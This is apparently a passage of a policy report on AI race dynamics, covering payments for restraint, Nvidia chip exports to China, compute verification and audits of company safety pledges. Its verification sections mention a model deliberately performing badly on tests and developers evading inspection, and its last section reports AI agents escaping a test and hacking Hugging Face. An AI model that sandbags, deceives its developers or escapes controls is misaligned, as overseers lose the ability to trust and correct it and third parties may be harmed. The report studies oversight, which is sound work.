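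| Payment | Can the payer stop the benefit? | Does it speed up the recipient's AI work? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No, unless the hardware includes a lock | Yes |
| Rented compute | Yes, at once | Yes, while access lasts |
| Access to a model | Yes, but users keep what they learned from it | Yes, especially in coding and research |
| Share of profits | Future payments only | Only if the recipient spends it on AI |
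| Equity | Rarely, unless a government seizes the shares | Only if the recipient sells or borrows against them |
| Security guarantee | Yes | No |

A company loses less by coming second if it gets a share of the winner's profits or equity, which is also the idea behind the windfall clause. If it owned a tenth of its strongest competitor, for example, it would still have a tenth of that competitor's value. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns so that extreme profits would go to its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring, notes that the restructuring removed the cap but left the nonprofit with equity worth close to $200 billion. That equity went to a charity, so it doesn't reduce what a competitor would lose by coming second.

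Security guarantees match the fear that drives states to race, but they are the currency that failed in Ukraine.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The United States is already using chips as a bargaining tool. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia, the leading supplier, designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules. In 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 as well, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to Chinese supplies of rare-earth magnets. The Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chip.

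In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more capable H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports may not reduce supplies for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must follow screening procedures, an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States, and the importer pays a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the country. None of these conditions requires a Chinese developer to test its models for danger, limit its training or admit an inspector.

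Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials had seen export bans push Chinese companies to improve their own chips. They hoped that selling the H200 while withholding newer designs would slow that effort and preserve the American lead. The account also describes the H200 as fully capable of training large modern models.

The Chinese companies that the United States had approved to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba and Tencent, pulled back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States and wanted to support domestic suppliers. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s ended up in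 storage in Hong Kong after Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports.

Nvidia nevertheless sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. On 16 November the Commerce Department had announced licence requirements for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies were using them in foreign data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

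Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks to Xi on 19 November, and China's account of their meeting did not include them. But Trump told Fox News that week that he might allow sales of Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. That weakens the chips as a bargaining tool, because China has little reason to make concessions for something it expects to get by waiting.

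China can also withhold goods. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. The two governments could trade minerals for chips fairly easily, since customs officers can count both. Neither has publicly proposed trading chips for slower AI development, which would also require a way to monitor that development.

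### Sharing benefits in return for safety rules

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits are meant for countries without frontier developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such ideas, describes two inducements for states to join an agreement, a joint research laboratory and access to AI resources and technology. It cites a suggestion by Claire Dennis and colleagues that leading states might also see sharing as a way to gain foreign customers. Robert Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme that would also penalize uncertified states, by requiring any state that wants certification to restrict trade in AI products with them. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined payments with trade restrictions.

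*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project that would publish its safety findings for everyone but license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states. Countries that stayed out would miss the cheap licences, which would reduce free-riding. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes a draft article that obliges members only to work in good faith towards global sharing. The article specifies no sum, payer or deadline, and Ecuador received almost nothing even though it had set a price.

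Countries with no frontier developer have little development to give up, but they can host data centres, supply components or shelter a company avoiding another country's rules. Paying them not to could therefore close off these ways around the rules. It wouldn't persuade the United States or China to slow down, and the research project would have to offer either country more than that country could build alone.

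### Paying a rival with the means to race

Chips and model access are strange payments for restraint because they can help the recipient race. Civilian nuclear aid is a precedent. The plutonium in India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller disputes the wider danger in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that energy programmes also bring a country more scrutiny and give it more to lose from sanctions.

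Paying in chips can greatly increase the minimum payment. In the payment formula given earlier, a patient recipient whom the payer has a 10 per cent chance of catching in each period needs at least 2.11 times what it would gain by racing. If every dollar's worth of chips also raises that gain by 30 cents, the minimum payment rises to about 5.8 times the original gain. If each dollar's worth raises it by 50 cents, no quantity of chips is enough, because each additional dollar's worth raises the required payment by more than a dollar. A payer should therefore prefer money or market access where it can, although these figures are only an original illustration.

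Defenders of paying in chips can reply that the recipient might otherwise build its own and escape outside influence. This is the American case for selling the H200. It is plausible, but it would be much stronger if Washington had asked for some restraint in return. Older chips also help a buyer less than the newest ones, although the buyer can compensate by using more of them.

A more promising reply is to rent out the benefit. A payer could provide compute from its own data centres and cut it off after a breach, so the recipient would lose both the payment and the means to race. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list hardware controls that might do something similar for exported chips, such as licences that expire and limits on how many chips can work together, though they acknowledge that some of these aren't ready to use.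 Even with perfect controls, the recipient could run its hospitals on rented compute and move its own chips to military research, a problem familiar from the Russian missile programme.

Joint research has a similar weakness. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that international safety projects could spread technology with dangerous uses and give leading laboratories an excuse to do less safety work themselves. It recommends strict membership rules, information security and a role for the laboratories' own researchers. Strict membership rules would exclude some of the countries that most need an inducement, so the project would have to share finished products, such as medicines, more widely than the methods behind them.

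### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A company can also compensate a rival by agreeing not to compete with it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter gives a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

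The promise in OpenAI's charter addresses the danger in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, where a leader cuts safety because a follower is close behind. If the follower stops, the leader can be careful without losing its lead. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help would also have a reason to become safer before the final stage. But the charter names nobody to judge whether a rival qualifies, so OpenAI would have to rule against its own interests when success looked closest. It would face no stated penalty for deciding that its rival wasn't safe enough. Its help could also speed up the leader unless the agreement set a safe pace.

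The charter has stronger legal backing than most company promises. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the company "will use" to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) lists the use of those principles among that state's conditions. Neither provision specifies when the company would have to stop competing, so a court would have little basis for resolving a disagreement between OpenAI and a state.

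OpenAI's chief executive doesn't repeat the promise in *Our principles*, published in April 2026 (Altman, 2026). He instead expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and the company's agreement with California remains in force, so Euronews (2026) went too far in concluding that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In September Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual mission report that it still stands by the promise, and to describe how it has prepared to keep it.

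## Technical studies of what outsiders can verify

A government that pays or threatens a rival to make it hold back needs to know whether the rival complies. How much it can learn about the rival's AI work depends on who cooperates. A satellite can photograph a data centre without anyone's consent. Chip makers and cloud providers know who bought or rented the chips, but usually only the developer can show what it is computing.

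### Watching without help

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this heat to estimate the size of data centres. According to its *Methodology*, analysts search satellite images for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore roughly how much power the computers can draw. They then infer the number of chips from that power and the chips the owner is thought to have.

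At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a local permit. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch expects 80 per cent of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 700 and 1,400. This precision is enough to detect a huge new project, but not to prove that a rival has exceeded a limit by a fifth.

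Some errors are larger. Epoch's analysts once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated an unrealistic 1,500 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Trackers also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

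On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. An intelligence agency could presumably find more, because Epoch concentrates on large, recent sites and works mostly from public sources. But Epoch has its clearest view of the United States, where companies file detailed permits, and a government monitoring China would often lack such documents.

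Sales records provide a separate check. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Anyone who could see its deliveries could estimate how much compute most developers might have. But smuggling makes this estimate less reliable. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that each handled deals worth more than $100 million.

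An outsider can also test a developer's published models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, lists the limits of this approach. It misses unreleased models, a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and fake the answers, and the answers don't show how the developer trained the model. Spies and hackers might learn more. But in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) doubt that spying could give a state steady access to the details of everything a rival computes.

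### Help from chip makers and cloud providers

A chip maker can check where its chips are by timing their replies. A trusted server sends a coded question, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network also causes delays. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects the method to identify the country a chip is in.

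The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether compulsory chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the requirement, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips.

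On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. This is good evidence that chips can be tracked, but a tool for willing customers is much easier to build than one that can withstand a determined smuggler.

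The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for exported chips. In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared it for the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Commerce Department could require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave the department a year to act and counted "periodic" audits as a sufficient mechanism. Rehman admits to having no legal expertise, but makes the sound objection that owners who know when auditors are coming can hide the evidence.

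Even perfect location checks would do little for mutual restraint. The United States would learn where exported chips were, but China would learn nothing about American data centres, and neither would know what the chips were computing. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes another objection, that foreign buyers might abandon chips they regarded as surveillance devices.

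Cloud providers know who rents their chips and for how long. Under a Commerce Department rule of November 2026, a data centre needs a licence if it gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* explains that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group, and that operators must investigate who owns their customers. These provisions make it harder to split a large job into small orders, though a customer with a good enough chain of shell companies might still manage it.

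Chip makers could build chips that keep a protected log of what they run. Some of the necessary security features are already common, but Harack and colleagues expect the rest to take several years, because manufacturers have to design new chips and then replace enough of the old ones. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust the logs from Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have to trust those from Huawei's.

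### Help from the developer

Separate monitoring devices avoid part of this problem, because two rivals could build them together from older, simpler chips. One kind copies the data passing between AI chips, so that inspectors can compare it with what the developer says it is running. Another measures electricity use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months to design, build and install, but acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of doing so at scale are unknown. Money may not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at about $38 billion, so even $380 million of monitoring equipment would add only 1 per cent.

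Inspectors can also check training records by rerunning parts of the training. Suppose a developer has falsified 5 per cent of its records, and inspectors rerun 50 pieces chosen at random. If rerunning a false record always exposes it, inspectors have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developer has falsified only 1 per cent, the chance drops to 39 per cent. A developer could also design data and code to fool the reruns.

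The records contain trade secrets and sometimes military ones, so rivals need a way to check them without reading them. Harack and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. While the developer trains or runs a model, the hardware produces a short code from the model, data and software. The code reveals nothing about them, but any later change to them would produce a different code.
2. The developer sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
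3. Computers there confirm that the files match the code.
4. The other side's secret tests run on the files, and only the results leave the building.

Some leading chips already have confidential computing features that could produce the codes, and monitored network equipment could produce them for other chips. Each side would still have to make sure that the other's test software wasn't stealing secrets, and the arrangement would have to withstand attacks by two of the world's best intelligence services. The test results could also be misleading, because a model might deliberately perform badly. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model meets a technical rule doesn't prove that it is safe.

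The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, would start with human inspectors instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give them continuous physical access to AI chips until tamper-resistant devices were ready. The draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

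The institute chose such a low number because 16 H100s, running at half their rated speed, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, the 750 H100s that fall under the American cloud rule's threshold would need about 16 days. A limit of 16 H100s would mean monitoring many universities and small companies as well as frontier developers.

### How soon it could work

| Question | Whose help is needed? | Readiness |
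|---|---|---|
| How large is a big data centre? | Nobody's | In use, with wide error margins |
| Which country is a chip in? | Chip maker's | Early use; little evidence against smugglers |
| Who rents it? | Cloud provider's | Ownership checks now required by US rule |
| Is it training a model or serving users? | Data-centre owner's | Inspectors could start soon; devices need development |
| Did a secret model pass a test? | Developer's | Some hardware exists; the full system doesn't |

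Harack and colleagues conclude that governments couldn't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI weapons. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get around the technical methods until engineers have solved a long list of problems. They consider interviews and rewards for whistleblowers closer to ready. The Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines.

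These reviews don't independently confirm one another, because Miles Brundage contributed to both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher to both the Oxford report and his own institute's proposal. Most of their estimates are also judgements about equipment that nobody had tested against a hostile state, so the five-year figure is best read as an informed guess.

### What stays hidden

Better training methods, which satellites can't detect, would erode any limit on compute. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a training run at a fixed limit could after three years achieve what takes eight times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well, and enforce the restriction through interviews and whistleblowers. If each of 200 people who know about a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it,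 the chance that somebody does is 87 per cent. But developing a new algorithm may take only ten people, and the chance would then be less than 10 per cent.

A developer could also spread its work over small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that this would lose little efficiency, so their scheme has to cover small data centres too. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Running 5,000 H100s at half speed for three months would exceed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit almost 40 times, so a system designed for projects of that size could miss much of what the institute wants to stop.

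Internal use of unreleased models is also hard for outsiders to detect. A developer could train a model under inspection, pass every test and then secretly use the model to help design the next one. If this work used only a small share of the company's chips, its power use could fall within a power meter's margin of error.

Even at a large, visible site, an outsider can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. The same chips do both, and a company can switch between the two uses by loading different software. The two are also becoming harder to distinguish because developers now train models partly by having them attempt tasks, which involves generating answers much as they would for customers.

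These gaps matter because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a cheat will choose the least watched route. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only 20 per cent at secret ones, a careful cheat would use a secret one and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

### Silos or laboratories

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) help to place AI among earlier arms. They classified 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Long-range missiles are easy to tell from civilian technology and have few uses, so states could limit them with little intrusion. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but they are narrow enough for states to tolerate inspectors. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies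 that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" because detecting cheating conflicts most with protecting secrets there.

Governments can count large data centres from outside, as they can missile silos, so an agreement to build none above a certain size could rely mainly on satellites. The activity inside them falls in the dead zone, because the same chips and models can serve a hospital, a bank or an army. A limit on training or on internal use would need inspectors or devices on the premises. Governments could make these easier to accept by keeping AI data centres away from military sites, as Harack and colleagues advise. The neutral data centre serves the same purpose as the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, but would be far harder to build and to trust.

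## Audits of AI companies' promises and disclosures

Inspectors can't yet check what a frontier developer's chips are computing, so most of what outsiders know about its safety work comes from the developer itself. Outsiders can still compare what companies publish with their promises.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden administration. They agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft and report what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

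The team split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Two of its four members separately answered every question for every company. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The team counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports.

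The 16 companies scored 53.3 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent, though Apple had had only five months to act. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of them at zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for this promise and its results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure. Companies averaged 34.4 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

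The highest score, 92.2 per cent for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those companies passed automatically. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had strong commercial reasons to do.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and a company may protect its model weights well and sensibly keep the details secret. But the scoring could also be generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

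A high score doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the promises better. Researchers who study treaties also have difficulty telling whether signing changed behaviour.

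The team recommends promises that are precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. The White House Accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

### Safety policies after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each company would publish a frontier safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It would define an intolerable level of risk in the policy, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included Zhipu of China, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so the promise covered companies on both sides of the main geopolitical divide.

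Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had policies by the time of the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the Paris deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI produced only a draft, which applied to models it had not begun to develop. It promised a final version within three months but took six. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later counted 12 companies with published policies. Zhipu and the French developer Mistral were among the signatories missing from its list.

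*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best feature of every policy would have reached only 52 per cent. Most policies gave no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability level at which development would stop, so the central promise made in Seoul was hard to apply. This is a hard standard for a new industry, since aviation has had decades to learn how to measure its risks, but the companies had volunteered to set limits.

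Nobody has authority to rule on whether a company has broken its promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating its Seoul promise. Google had called the early release experimental and maintained that it was keeping its commitments, and the dispute ended without a ruling.

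### Reports and report cards

The G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has collected companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them. Much of the material is long descriptive text, so a customer can't easily use it to tell which of two companies is more careful.

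Two indices score companies on such material. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 questions about how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

This fall happened partly because Stanford made the index's questions harder and added companies, including xAI, that disclosed very little. But IBM scored 95 on the same questions, so a high score was still possible. IBM gives up less by being open because it isn't racing to build the most capable model.

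The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies on safety. The panel's grades have mostly risen.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
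| Zhipu | D | F | D |

Both trends can be real, since a company may test its models more thoroughly while disclosing less about its training data and compute. Small changes in a company's grade mean little because the institute changed its criteria between editions. Zhipu fell to an F and recovered within a year, probably partly because of the grading. In December 2025 no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

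These scores are easier to compare than the G7 reports, but as in other industries, a D will change little unless somebody with power over the company penalises the company for it. A grade can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic had the highest grade in December 2025 and withdrew its best-known safety promise within three months.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company pledged not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of these industry recommendations used to be Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version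 3.4* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains why the company revised its policy. Its tests had failed to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. The company had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too ambiguous to do that. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness. Finally, some of the safeguards required for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since a RAND report described the strictest level of security as "currently not possible".

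These reasons rest on the policy's argument that if a careful developer stops and others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Others saw the change as a retreat. Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*, and Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing down. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to pause. The company presents the timing as honest because it changed the policy openly before reaching the levels it couldn't manage. The pledge was also weaker than its reputation, since the 2024 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival raced ahead without any.

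An earlier, smaller warning came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards just over a week before applying that level for the first time. The revised standard excluded theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the risks at that level came mainly from users tricking the model, not from employees stealing it. That may well be right, but a standard does not bind a company that can change it shortly before having to meet it.

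Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff or that doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will match their safety, delaying if necessary.

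Neither promise covers a close race against one careless rival. This is the most dangerous situation in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, and the one in which a commitment would be most useful to everyone else. In its policy, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it did pause some work in the summer of 2026, but it remains free to decide whether to pause in such a race.

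Both promises also depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and the company admits that it will often know too little to be sure whether the promises apply. Better disclosure by OpenAI or Google would therefore make Anthropic's promises more binding. This is the strongest practical argument for transparency between companies, but it holds only if all of them are willing to slow down together.

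In return for the weaker pledge, Anthropic offers more information. It publishes reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports once its models reach the "highly capable" level. Another outside reviewer will check about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. A separate roadmap lists goals on which Anthropic will grade itself, but these are "not hard commitments". By April 2026, the company had announced that it met two of these goals (Anthropic 2026). One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is much easier than completing them.

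One advantage of the older, more precise rules was that they set deadlines, so people could check whether a company had acted on time, which they can't do with a goal that has no date. In 2024 Anthropic checked its conduct against the rules and found several small breaches, including a set of tests that it had finished three days late.

OpenAI and Google had already made their policies depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google's policy of February 2025 is vaguer, saying that Google's use of the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt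 similar protocols".

The companies have a point, since a developer that holds back alone loses business and the danger remains. But OpenAI's policy lets it loosen safeguards when a rival is reckless, without requiring it to tighten them when a rival is more cautious. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard in response to xAI, Google could then cite OpenAI to justify relaxing its own. Anthropic's policy does encourage a little tightening, by promising a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it costs no more, though this would not necessarily involve delaying anything.

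### Turning promises into duties

A law binds every company at once, so it can remove the excuse that others aren't doing the same. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a frontier safety policy, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

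*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that, under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they know most about the technology, then checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow a similar plan. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety policies and incident reporting as the common elements of the three states' laws.

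The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper, requiring developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Most do so by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, they send their safety policies and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

| Law | In force | Time allowed to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
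|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny relative to the size of these companies. A company that only just meets California's revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026. Such a fine barely reduces the gain from racing in the earlier payoff table. A European fine on a company with $40 billion in sales could reach $1.2 billion, which would hurt, but a developer that expected to win a lasting lead might still consider it worth paying.

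California also leaves each company to write the rules it must obey. A developer may weaken its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would have permitted Anthropic's rewrite. Because companies can be fined for breaking precise promises, they have a reason to make vague ones. Anthropic already meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so the law may not cover its more ambitious goals.

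### The first tests of enforcement

Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a frontier developer under these laws by early December 2026. An early complaint shows why enforcement may be hard. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model with high hacking ability without the safeguards its own policy required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the policy's wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, such a dispute would have been about the company's reputation. A state prosecutor can now take it to court, but will have to prove what the ambiguous wording meant.

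A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how state officials decided that this didn't meet the threshold for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four types of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A near miss can therefore go unreported, although regulators need to learn from near misses. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, blames the gap on Newsom's 2024 veto of his broader bill, SB 1047.

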